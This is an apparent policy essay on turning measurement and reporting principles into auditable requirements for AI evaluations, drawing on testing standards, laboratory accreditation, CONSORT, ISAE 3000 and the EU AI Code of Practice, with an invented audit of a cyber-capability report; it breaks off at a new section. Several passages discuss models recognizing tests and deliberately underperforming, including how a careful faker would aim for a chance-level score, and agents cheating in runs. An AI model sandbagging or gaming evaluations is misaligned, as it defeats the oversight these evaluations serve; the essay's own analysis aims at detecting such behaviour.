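The American Psychological Association published technical recommendations for psychological tests in 1954. Two education bodies, now called AERA and NCME, soon published their own, according to *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues. The three organizations replaced both documents with joint standards in 1966. *History of the Standards* lists later editions from 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014.

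Validity has been central throughout, but its meaning has changed. The 1954 recommendations listed four types: content, predictive, concurrent and construct validity. Content validity meant that the questions covered the subject, predictive validity meant that scores predicted a later outcome, and concurrent validity meant that scores agreed with another measure taken at about the same time. The 1966 edition merged the predictive and concurrent types, leaving three. Test publishers could treat the types as alternatives and choose the easiest, for example by having experts look over the questions without checking what the scores meant. The 1985 edition made validity a single concept with several kinds of evidence. Since 1999, testers have had to build an argument for each proposed use, much as Messick and Kane recommended.

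These changes to the definition of validity are only weak evidence against it as a lasting principle, because they happened when testers found faults in their own reasoning, not because computers replaced paper. Even so, a profession that teaches the principle has to update its exams. The answer "this test has content validity" might have earned full marks in 1970 but would look incomplete now.

The standards accommodate new technology by keeping the general chapters, on subjects such as validity and reliability, separate from chapters on particular applications. NCME's *Testing Standards* lists technology among the five areas that received special attention in the 2014 edition. A committee announced in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is now revising the standards again. Respondents to the survey by Zahner and colleagues had asked for standards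 on AI and automation. At a 2026 session, AERA and NCME presented major changes to the chapters on psychological, workplace and educational testing and on program evaluation. The general chapters seem to stay stable while the applications change, but the session was the last of three, and the committee may be changing the general chapters too.

Nobody routinely inspects tests for compliance with the standards, though courts and government reviewers sometimes consult them. The standards warn against judging a test by checklist and leave much to professional judgment. This may help explain why, as Schimmack complained, so few psychologists quantified construct validity.

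### Laboratories with different instruments and the same rules

Assessors can examine a laboratory that tests drinking water and one that tests steel cables under the same standard, ISO/IEC 17025, even though the two have little equipment in common. The standard dates from 1999, with new editions in 2005 and 2017. Laboratories can use the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, to deal with uncertainty. Seven international scientific and standards bodies first published it in 1993, and the version that laboratories cite today is the 1995 text with minor corrections.

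The GUM has lasted partly because its rules don't depend on the instrument. Whatever it measures, a laboratory can draw up an uncertainty budget and multiply the combined standard uncertainty *u* by a coverage factor *k*, usually about 2, to get an expanded uncertainty with roughly 95% coverage:

U = k × u.

Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant in water is 50 milligrams per liter, and a laboratory measures 48 with a standard uncertainty of 1.5. The expanded uncertainty is twice that, or 3, so the true value could plausibly be from 45 to 51, and the customer can't be confident that the water is legal. The same arithmetic applies to the breaking strength of a cable.

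Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must report a result's uncertainty if it affects whether the result meets a limit, if it matters to the result's validity or use, or if the customer asks. ILAC (2021), a global association of accreditation bodies now called Global ACI, notes that this wording didn't change between the 2005 and 2017 editions. The 2017 edition, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), did replace some prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones. It also replaced "quality" with "validity" in several places, although BMTA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Ensuring the Validity of Results* (2021) treats this as a new name for an old concept.

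Laboratories also have to validate each method for its intended use. In the standard's example, a laboratory has a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water and validates it separately for human serum.

ILAC says that guidance for particular sectors "proved necessary" in addition to the general rules, and it lists separate documents for chemistry, microbiology and electrical testing, among others. In a test that only shows whether a substance is present, for example, a plus-or-minus figure may make no sense, and the laboratory can report the chance of a false positive or false negative instead. Even so, nearly three decades after the GUM appeared, ILAC wrote that the evaluation of uncertainty had "still not matured equally well in all areas of testing."

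Proficiency tests also connect the general rules to particular techniques. An organizer sends the same or similar samples to several laboratories and compares their results. If a reference value is available, the organizer can score each laboratory with

E = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²),

and a score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Suppose the reference value is 10.0 ± 0.1 and a laboratory reports 10.4 ± 0.2. Its score is about 1.8, so it fails. If it had reported 10.4 ± 0.5, it would have scored about 0.8 and passed. The formula penalizes a laboratory for being more confident than its accuracy justifies, whatever instrument it used. A laboratory could pass by claiming a huge uncertainty, but customers with a legal limit to meet would find its results useless. Between these tests, laboratories can check themselves by measuring reference materials and repeating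 earlier measurements, as described in ANSI's *Ensuring the Validity of Results in ISO/IEC 17025:2017*.

Compliance checks on laboratories are much stricter than those in psychology. Accreditation bodies assess the laboratories and evaluate one another under ILAC's international arrangement. If a laboratory doesn't routinely report uncertainty, ILAC wants assessors to find out how it decides when to report it. ILAC also suggests that laboratories disclose any component of uncertainty they couldn't estimate, such as the error from taking the sample. AI evaluators could easily do the same for uncertainty due to prompt wording.

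*Validating Methods, Procedures, and Instructions for ISO/IEC 17025* (Long, 2016) reports that one accreditation body cited laboratories most often under the section on methods and their validation. Long thinks this was partly because the standard used "method" and "procedure" interchangeably, while laboratories did not. A general requirement can therefore be specific enough for assessors to find failures, but some of these may come from unclear wording rather than bad measurement.

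### Clinical trials and the CONSORT checklist

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to treatment by chance. CONSORT is a checklist of what they should report so that readers can judge the trial. It was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025.

One of its central items is allocation concealment. If a doctor who enrolls patients knows that the next one will get the new drug, the doctor may hold that place for someone healthier, which would make the drug look better than it is. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the assignments hidden in sealed envelopes or on a central computer. The 2001 checklist covered allocation concealment, the random sequence, blinding, sample size and the flow of patients through the trial, and the current one still does.

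*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) added seven items to the checklist, revised three and deleted one, after a survey of 317 people and consultation with 30 experts. The new items include data sharing, patient involvement and how researchers looked for harms. The deleted item, on whether the findings generalize, became part of the item on limitations. Hopewell and colleagues expect further revisions and say the checklist would become less useful without them.

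CONSORT 2025 says its checklist is only for reporting and should not be used to grade a trial's quality. A badly designed trial can still have a complete report, so in AI evaluation CONSORT is a better precedent for documenting elicitation or reporting uncertainty than for judging construct validity.

More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for reporting trials, by 2012. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarized 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It compared journals that endorsed the checklist with journals that didn't on 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25, though only five differences were statistically significant. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%).

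None of those evaluations was a randomized experiment, so better journals may have been more likely to endorse CONSORT. Three of the reviewers also led CONSORT's development. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, a review of stroke trials, found that endorsement was still associated with fuller reporting after adjusting for factors such as the journal's prominence. This makes a real effect more likely but doesn't prove it. Turner and colleagues couldn't find out how strictly journals enforced the checklist, and an endorsement could be just a recommendation in the instructions to authors.

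Reporting of clinical trials has improved but is still poor. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial*, used a language model to check 21,041 articles. On average, trials published up to 1990 reported 27% of the items checked, those from the 1990s 34%, and those since 2010 57%. Only 16% of all the articles described how the researchers concealed the allocation. Human reviewers judged 81% of the model's decisions in a sample of articles fully correct, and errors at that rate are unlikely to explain such a large gap in reporting. A principle can evidently remain sound for decades while most researchers fail to report whether they followed it.

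People who check the reports don't always agree either. Srinivasan and colleagues' human reviewers had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) re-rated 41 AI trials that another team had rated, and the agreement score between the two sets of ratings was 0.65.

### How an AI extension aged

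Extensions adapt CONSORT to new kinds of trial by adding items to its core checklist. For example, one extension covers trials that randomize whole hospitals or villages, and another covers trials that stop early if the results are clear enough. When an extension proves widely useful, the developers can move parts of it into the core, as they did in 2025 with items on harms and outcomes.

CONSORT-AI, the extension for trials of AI in medicine, came out in 2020 with 14 items. Two reviews have since checked how well researchers follow it. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials, mostly of conventional systems such as software that highlights suspicious tissue during a colonoscopy. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026)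 examined 74 reports on generative AI, nearly all of them about language models. The table gives the share of trials that reported each item.

| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | 100% | 95% |
| Whether others can get the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |
| How researchers obtained and selected the input data | 97% | 12% |
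| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4% |
| How researchers handled poor-quality input data | 63% | 0% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply, whereas Ko and colleagues left such cases out. Ko and colleagues also counted an item as met only if the report answered every question they had derived from it. When they gave partial credit, the figure for obtaining input data rose from 12% to 46%, but the figure for poor-quality data rose only to 5%.

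The three items about input data seem to have fitted generative AI badly, even allowing for the stricter scoring. CONSORT-AI designed them for data such as medical images, whose resolution and format researchers can check in advance. In a chatbot trial, patients type the input during the conversation, and a minimum image resolution has no obvious equivalent.

The extension also lacks items needed for generative AI, such as one specifically for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. Only 27% of the reports gave the system prompt. But the core checklist requires researchers to describe the treatment in "sufficient details to allow replication," which surely includes the system prompt. The general rule therefore covered a technology that the AI-specific items missed, which is good evidence that principles last longer than detailed guidance.

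The same case also shows the weakness of general rules, because most researchers left the prompt out anyway. They might have included it if the checklist had named it. Only nine of the reports cited CONSORT-AI, and those met 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. This may partly be because more careful researchers are more likely to use the checklist. Only three of the 52 journals in the earlier review recommended or required CONSORT-AI.

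### Whether AI is too different

A chemist can buy a reference material with a certified concentration of lead, but an AI evaluator can't get a model with a certified level of hacking skill. Several institutes could still test the same fixed model and compare their results, as laboratories do when no reference value exists. Agreement would be reassuring, but the institutes could all be wrong in the same way if they shared a poor agent framework.

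AI systems also change quickly. Doctors can still learn about a drug from a good 2005 trial because the molecule is the same, while a trial of a 2024 chatbot may reveal little about its successor. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) criticizes many existing guidelines for assuming that the treatment stays the same. The testing standards took about thirty years to move from separate types of validity to a single concept, and AI evaluators may have less time to correct their mistakes.

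A defender of the analogy can reply that these principles were written for changing conditions. The GUM's rules cover most physical measurements, including ones made with instruments that didn't exist in 1993. This reply addresses the worry about new tests well, but it is weaker on new systems, because lead is the same substance whichever instrument detects it, whereas new AI models can gain abilities that evaluators haven't yet defined. CONSORT is a closer match because researchers mostly use it for new treatments, and its core has held up for drugs, surgery and software. However, its AI extension needed revision within six years, so AI evaluators should probably expect to rewrite their detailed guidance more often than doctors do.

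The more serious objection is that AI systems, unlike water samples, can respond to being measured. Psychologists have always faced a similar problem, because their subjects know they are taking a test and may want a particular result. Since the 1940s, personality questionnaires have included items to catch people who present themselves too favorably. Psychologists also have tests to detect people who fake memory loss, perhaps to win compensation. In one, the psychologist shows someone 50 pictures, then presents each again beside a new one and asks which is familiar. A person with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 15 or less would happen by chance only about three times in 1,000, so it suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them.

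An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to a model suspected of hiding a skill on a multiple-choice test. This method would catch only clumsy attempts, because a more careful faker, human or AI, would aim for 25, the score expected from guessing.

Clinical trials offer limited help with the problem of AI models recognizing tests. Patients in a blinded trial don't know which treatment they received, but they normally know that they are in a trial. Knowing this may change how they behave, but it should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison between treatments remains fair. A comparison between two AI models doesn't have this protection if one model is better at recognizing tests.

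In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute much less during them. Better calibration of the laboratory equipment would not have exposed this, because the exhaust really was cleaner during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They were checking external validity, or whether the test results held outside the laboratory, and the check worked because the software didn't detect that the cars were being tested. AI evaluators can also check external validity, but it is much harder for them to create realistic conditions that a model won't recognize as a test.

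## Turning a principle into a requirement an auditor can check

Regulators could fail Volkswagen's diesel cars because the law set a numerical limit on their exhaust gases. A principle like "test under realistic conditions" has no such limit, so auditors can't use it until someone turns it into a criterion. Accountants already have a standard for what makes a good criterion.

### What makes a criterion usable

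The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote ISAE 3000 for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. An accountant might use it to check a company's carbon emissions figures. Under this standard, auditors should take on such work only if the criteria they will apply are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria are clear to the people who will rely on the audit.

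A criterion can pass some of these tests and fail others. "The evaluator must report the token limit" is reliable, because two auditors would look for the same number and find it, but it is far from complete on its own. "The evaluator must try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities" comes much closer to what readers need to know, but two auditors could apply it very differently. If a developer had to reach a pass mark on a benchmark it chose itself, auditors would agree on the result, but the criterion wouldn't be neutral.

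ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria even for limited assurance, in which the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a failure. The standard presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from the law, or from a recognized expert body with a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. An auditor who relied on that presumption might never ask whether an official requirement for AI evaluations was clear enough to apply.

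### General enough to last, precise enough to fail

It is hard to write a criterion that is both reliable and durable. A requirement for "adequate elicitation" will never go out of date, but a developer can nearly always argue that it has complied. A specific requirement, such as 2.5 million tokens per task, makes failure clear, but that number is already out of date.

The European Union's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for each commitment. The drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version either, and chose to sharpen the reporting commitments instead.

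Some numbers last longer than others, so the choice is less stark than it may seem. A token limit depends on what current models can do with the tokens. By contrast, the guidelines by Kelly and colleagues for trials of how AI affects people's performance set a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. Researchers may find that too strict, but its meaning won't change as models improve. A budget in money is somewhere in between. If an evaluator has to match the resources of an attacker who has €10,000, the test automatically gets more tokens as tokens become cheaper, but the figure would still need revising if attackers became richer.

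A requirement can also be precise without specifying a number. For example, "Report how much the score rose when the token budget last doubled" has a definite answer for any model and budget. It doesn't set a limit on the acceptable rise, a problem that the stopping rules for elicitation only partly solve.

### Three strengths of requirement

Each of the four principles can become a requirement to disclose something, to follow a stated procedure, or to do enough to support the claim.

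| Principle | Disclosed | Carried out by a stated procedure | Adequate for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The report defines the construct and states the claim | The evaluator wrote out each step from score to claim and checked rival explanations | The evidence supports every step, for the intended use |
| Elicitation | The report gives the prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and safeguards | The evaluator tuned the settings on separate items, plotted score against budget and recorded why runs failed | The effort at least matches that of the attacker or user in the claim |
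| Control of contamination and evaluation awareness | The report describes where the items came from, what the agent could reach and any signs of awareness | The evaluator tested the isolation and searched transcripts chosen by a stated method | Any remaining exposure or awareness is too small to change the conclusion |
| Reporting uncertainty | The report gives the number of items and runs, the interval and what it covers | The evaluator chose the sample size in advance and allowed for related items | The claim holds across the whole interval, and after likely errors that the interval leaves out |

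Two auditors would usually agree on whether a report discloses a required number or description, because it is either there or not. They would agree less often if the requirement included a phrase like "in sufficient detail." METR and OpenAI had the same list of METR's recommendations but counted different numbers of them as adopted.

Auditors should also agree fairly well about procedures that leave a record at the time, such as a log showing that the evaluator froze the settings before the final run. A procedure that the evaluator describes only afterward is harder to judge. An evaluator can also follow a good procedure carefully and still get a misleading score.

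Assessing adequacy mostly takes expert judgment, though some checks need only arithmetic, such as whether a danger threshold lies inside a confidence interval. Auditors should also find it easier to agree that a claim fails than that it passes, because one serious gap is enough to reject a claim, while accepting it means being satisfied that no serious gap remains.

Criteria that cover only disclosure and procedure would fail ISAE 3000's test of completeness, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a model on the market needs to know whether the claim is well supported. Accountants also offer a more limited service, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they report what they found and leave the conclusion to the reader. AI auditors could offer something similar, as long as nobody mistook it for an opinion on the model's safety.

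### The wording of the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies these principles to companies by setting out safety and security commitments for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, uses the Code to assess companies that rely on it, but following the Code isn't conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the EU's AI Act.

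Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. The glossary defines each term, but the definitions leave much to the auditor's judgment.

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Difficulty for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" and free of flaws that could undermine them | Read literally, hardly any evaluation would pass |
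| External validity | Results are "suitably calibrated" to stand in for the model's behavior outside the test | There is no measure of how close is close enough |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Somebody has to repeat the test or examine the materials |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | The forefront moves, and companies keep some of it secret |

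The definition of internal validity is both too strict and too loose. After its demanding opening, it lists many ways to demonstrate internal validity, including large samples, canary strings and close inspection of transcripts. But it says only that a signatory "may" use them, so an auditor can't fail a company for omitting any particular one. Neither Appendix 3 nor the glossary mentions construct validity. A company could meet the definition of internal validity by accurately measuring the wrong ability, and the auditor would have to object under external validity instead.

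The term "state of the art" keeps the requirement from going out of date, because an auditor in 2030 would apply the methods of 2030. But the auditor first has to find out what those methods are, and the people who know best may work for the company under audit. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept as best, so a bad habit they all shared might count. State-of-the-art methods have to go beyond best practice, but the Code doesn't specify how an auditor should recognize them.

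Appendix 3.2 is more definite about how much elicitation is enough. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, and the tools and agent framework that the model is likely to have in use. An auditor can compare the test with the company's description of the misuser, but the company could understate the misuser's resources. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft handle this better by defining outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar definition for misusers would give auditors a fixed standard to measure the test against.

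Some of the Code's requirements are already easy to check. For each relevant evaluation, the company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Two auditors would agree on whether there were five, but five may be too few to reveal a problem. If an agent cheated in 10% of its runs, five random runs would include no cheating 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run, an auditor needs

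n = log(0.05)/log(1 − f)

runs, where *f* is the share affected. That is 29 runs for a problem in 10% of them and 149 for a problem in 2%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and this formula would help it decide how many.

### Guidance since enforcement began

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office has few people to read the answers, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

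The new guidance deals more with who evaluates models than with what makes an evaluation good enough. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that evaluators had reviewed one another's work to inform future rules on conducting evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) followed in July. Its chapter on conducting evaluations covers the Commission's access to models and its choice of independent experts, but sets no test for the quality of an evaluation.

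The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Scoring evaluators is a sensible response to requirements that need expert judgment, but two well-qualified evaluators can still disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

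GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the general wording of the current requirements leaves developers considerable discretion, and that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Some of the paper's nine recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code.

More detailed guidance is possible without rewriting the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, adds good practice from other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist. Somebody could do the same for Appendix 3, perhaps starting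 from RAND's suggestions, which are meant to promote the same three qualities. Only the checklist would need revising as methods changed.

### Checklists for evaluation reports

Researchers have already written detailed checklists for disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: relevance to the threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, performance, baselines, and interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and designed the standard to measure the quality of reports, not of the evaluations themselves.

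STREAM makes its criteria more reliable by splitting them into parts. A report partly satisfies a criterion if it includes a listed minimum, and fully satisfies it if it also includes all or most of a longer list. If a company withholds details for security reasons, an independent body can see them and confirm in the report that they exist.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some criteria are alternatives, at most 23 apply to any one evaluation. At least one report partly satisfied 16 of these, but the counts for individual evaluations were much lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, and the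 Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19.

No report fully described the elicitation or stated concretely what result would prove its conclusion about the model wrong. The EU Code now requires companies to provide something close to such a statement, by reporting the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An auditor could use those conditions as a criterion set by the company itself.

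One of the cases shows how an omission can mislead. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version that the test's designers later recommended, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier version may have no longer been able to distinguish the two models. STREAM requires companies to point out such variations, which would at least have warned those readers.

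Kelly and colleagues go beyond disclosure in their 33 guidelines for randomized trials with human participants. They write each guideline as a requirement with a rationale, instructions and supporting evidence. They also set four levels of openness:

- **Disclosure:** researchers report whether they followed each practice, such as registering the study in advance, and how.
- **Sharing:** they deposit the data, code and other outputs where people can use them.
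- **Verification:** an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and that the code produces the reported results.
- **Repeatability:** other researchers test whether the finding survives a repeat of the same analysis, a different analysis, or new data.

Verification is the level that most resembles an audit. There is good reason to go beyond sharing, since Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. They also propose that researchers make stronger causal claims only when others can verify more of the work. An auditor could adopt this rule and accept only a tentative claim from an evaluator who had disclosed the settings but shared nothing. However, the levels don't measure whether a method is adequate. A trial could have perfect code and still measure typing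 speed when the claim was about programming skill, which is why Kelly and colleagues have a separate principle for construct validity.

A computer program can check the simplest disclosures. Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards tool to count how often published results omit particular settings. The limit on output length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9%. Every result from a test of agents lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers could seldom compare a score with anyone else's.

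A program applies its rules consistently, but the rules can be poor. For example, the tool uses the same 5% threshold for flagging divergent scores on every benchmark. On a small benchmark, two careful runs of the same model could differ by that much through chance. The flag would meet ISAE 3000's test of reliability, but an auditor who treated it as evidence of a fault would sometimes be wrong. Reuel and colleagues don't use it that way, and they assign no grades or pass marks.

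### How closely raters agree

Reed and colleagues found that applying STREAM required some subjective judgment, even with its detailed scoring guide. For most evaluations, two of the three researchers graded the report separately. All three then discussed disagreements, settling a few by majority vote. They also sent the results to the companies for comment. This is a careful way to reach a fair grade, but the published grades are the agreed ones, so they don't show how closely the grades of two auditors working alone would match.

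Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two auditors each mark 70% of a checklist's items as met. By chance, they would agree on 58% of the items (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Human reviewers of clinical trial reports had a similar agreement score. On a 20-item checklist, the two auditors would disagree about three items. If one failed item meant failing the audit, they could easily reach opposite verdicts.

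Reviewers seem to agree less when questions need more judgment. In Reuel and colleagues' study, two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations into categories such as type and purpose, with kappa between 0.865 and 0.895. Kappa averaged 0.524 for Bean and colleagues' reviewers, who also had to make harder judgments about benchmark papers. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. A better test would be to give the same evaluation reports to a group of auditors and calculate kappa separately for disclosure, procedure and adequacy.

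### Scoring companies from the outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compares the reported practices of eight AI developers with Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One entry records flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. Some of the companies, such as Meta, hadn't signed the Code, so the comparison shows how closely reported practices match the Code rather than whether companies complied with it.

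An outsider can record that a company varied the token limit, but usually can't tell whether it tried a high enough limit. A company that did excellent work and published none of it would look the same as one that did nothing. Judging companies by what they publish is a reasonable way to press them to publish more, but a poor way to find out whose elicitation was best.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers the part of the Code that requires external testing. The Code excuses a company if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. An outsider who found no external evaluation would need to know whether either exception applied before concluding that a signatory had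 violated the Code.

### An audit of a short evaluation report

An auditor with access to a company's records can do better. Suppose a developer publishes this invented report:

> We gave Model R 60 private tasks, each requiring it to find and exploit a flaw in one of 12 web applications. We used state-of-the-art elicitation, turned safeguards off, and gave the model a command line, internet access and 5 million tokens per task. It solved 3 tasks (5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 14%). This is below the 15% threshold we set in advance. Model R therefore cannot give criminals meaningful help in attacking company websites.

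The auditor asks for the item-level results, the transcripts and the log of settings, then works through the table of requirements.

| Principle | Disclosed | Carried out by a stated procedure | Adequate for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Partly: the report describes the tasks but doesn't define "meaningful help" | No: nothing connects the tasks to the claim | No: the model worked alone, but criminals would work with it |
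| Elicitation | Partly: the report gives the tools and token limit but not the prompts | No: the developer tried one prompt and one token limit | No: 41 of the 57 failed runs ended at the token limit |
| Control of contamination and evaluation awareness | Partly: the report mentions private tasks and internet access but not awareness | No: nobody had reviewed the transcripts | Contamination is not a concern here; awareness is unresolved |
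| Reporting uncertainty | Yes | No: the calculation treats all 60 tasks as independent | No: the corrected interval includes the threshold |

The elicitation finding is the most serious. All three successes came after the model had used more than 4 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have produced more. The log also doesn't support the report's phrase "state-of-the-art elicitation", because it shows no attempt to improve on the initial settings.

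The interval is also wrong. The three solved tasks all involved the same application, which gives an estimated correlation of 0.5 between tasks that share an application. With five tasks per application, the 60 tasks provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1% and 24%. The correlation estimate is rough because it is based on three successes, but the developer had no better basis for assuming that the tasks were independent.

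The contamination finding shows why an auditor shouldn't just count failures. The developer never checked whether the agent had looked up the answers, which would be a serious omission if the claim were that Model R is good at security work. Here, looking up answers could only have made the model seem more dangerous than it is. Test awareness could have the opposite effect, because a model that recognized the test might have failed on purpose. The auditor searches the transcripts and finds no remarks suggesting this, but their absence is weak evidence, so the question stays open.

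The auditor could conclude:

> The evidence supports the statement that Model R, working alone with one prompt and at most 5 million tokens per task, solved 3 of these 60 tasks. It does not support the broader claim that Model R cannot give criminals meaningful help. We could not determine whether the model recognized the test.

A second auditor might mark some of the "partly" entries differently. That wouldn't change the conclusion, because the weak elicitation, the wide interval and the mismatch between the tasks and the claim are each enough to reject the claim.

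Now suppose the developer tries again with 60 different applications and 50 million tokens per task, and the score stops rising well before the limit. The model solves one task, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 9%, and the developer claims only that Model R working alone can rarely exploit flaws of this kind. One auditor might accept this, while another might ask for a different agent framework or further training of the model first. Both positions are reasonable, and auditors couldn't use the table to choose between them, so accepting the new report takes much more judgment than rejecting the original did.

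### Box-ticking and "comply or explain"

Critics of checklists worry that companies will learn to fill them in without improving their tests. The invented developer could have spent an afternoon adding its prompts, a definition of "meaningful help" and a sentence about awareness, and earned full marks for disclosure without supporting its claim any better. A checklist can even make matters worse if readers mistake a complete report for a sound evaluation.

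One remedy is a "comply or explain" rule, under which a company must either follow each listed practice or state publicly that it didn't and why. Companies listed in Britain have followed such a rule for their boards since the 1990s. Under a version for AI evaluations, the developer of Model R would have had to explain publicly why it didn't test a higher token limit. If it had claimed that the score had stopped rising, the auditor could have shown from the logs that this was false. The developer could truthfully have cited cost, but readers could then have asked why criminals wouldn't pay the same amount.

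The EU Code already has a rule like this for protecting models from theft. It pairs each security objective with specific measures, such as encryption of a stated strength. A company can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. This is a good way to resolve the dilemma because the listed measures can change while the objective stays the same. Appendix 3 lacks such pairs for evaluations. Signatories must record why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, but they only have to show the AI Office these records if it asks.

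An evaluation requirement in the same form might have the objective "show that the token limit did not determine the result," with the default measure "repeat the failed tasks at twice the limit." An evaluator who couldn't afford to repeat them all could repeat a random sample and explain the choice. If a better method were developed, the people who maintain the guidance could replace the default and keep the objective.

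Developers have to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to present these as choices. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal the choices without forcing developers to make them in a particular way. The AI Office's small staff could then concentrate on the unusual choices.

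Explanations can become a form of box-ticking too. Some British companies have used standard phrases that reveal little, and an AI developer could write "not applicable to our risk profile" beside every omission. An auditor therefore has to judge whether each explanation is good enough, which brings back some of the expert judgment that the checklist was meant to reduce. This judgment is narrower, though, because the auditor assesses a specific omission and the reason given for it. The rule also exposes only departures from the list. If the list had not included an item about tasks that share an application, the developer of Model R would have had nothing to explain, and an auditor would have found the error only by knowing to look for it.

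## Examining auditors on evaluation principles

A professional exam could test whether auditors know to look for errors that aren't on any list, such as the error involving tasks that share an application. Several organizations already train or certify AI auditors, but their published syllabuses mostly cover governance, law and audit procedure.

### What current syllabuses cover

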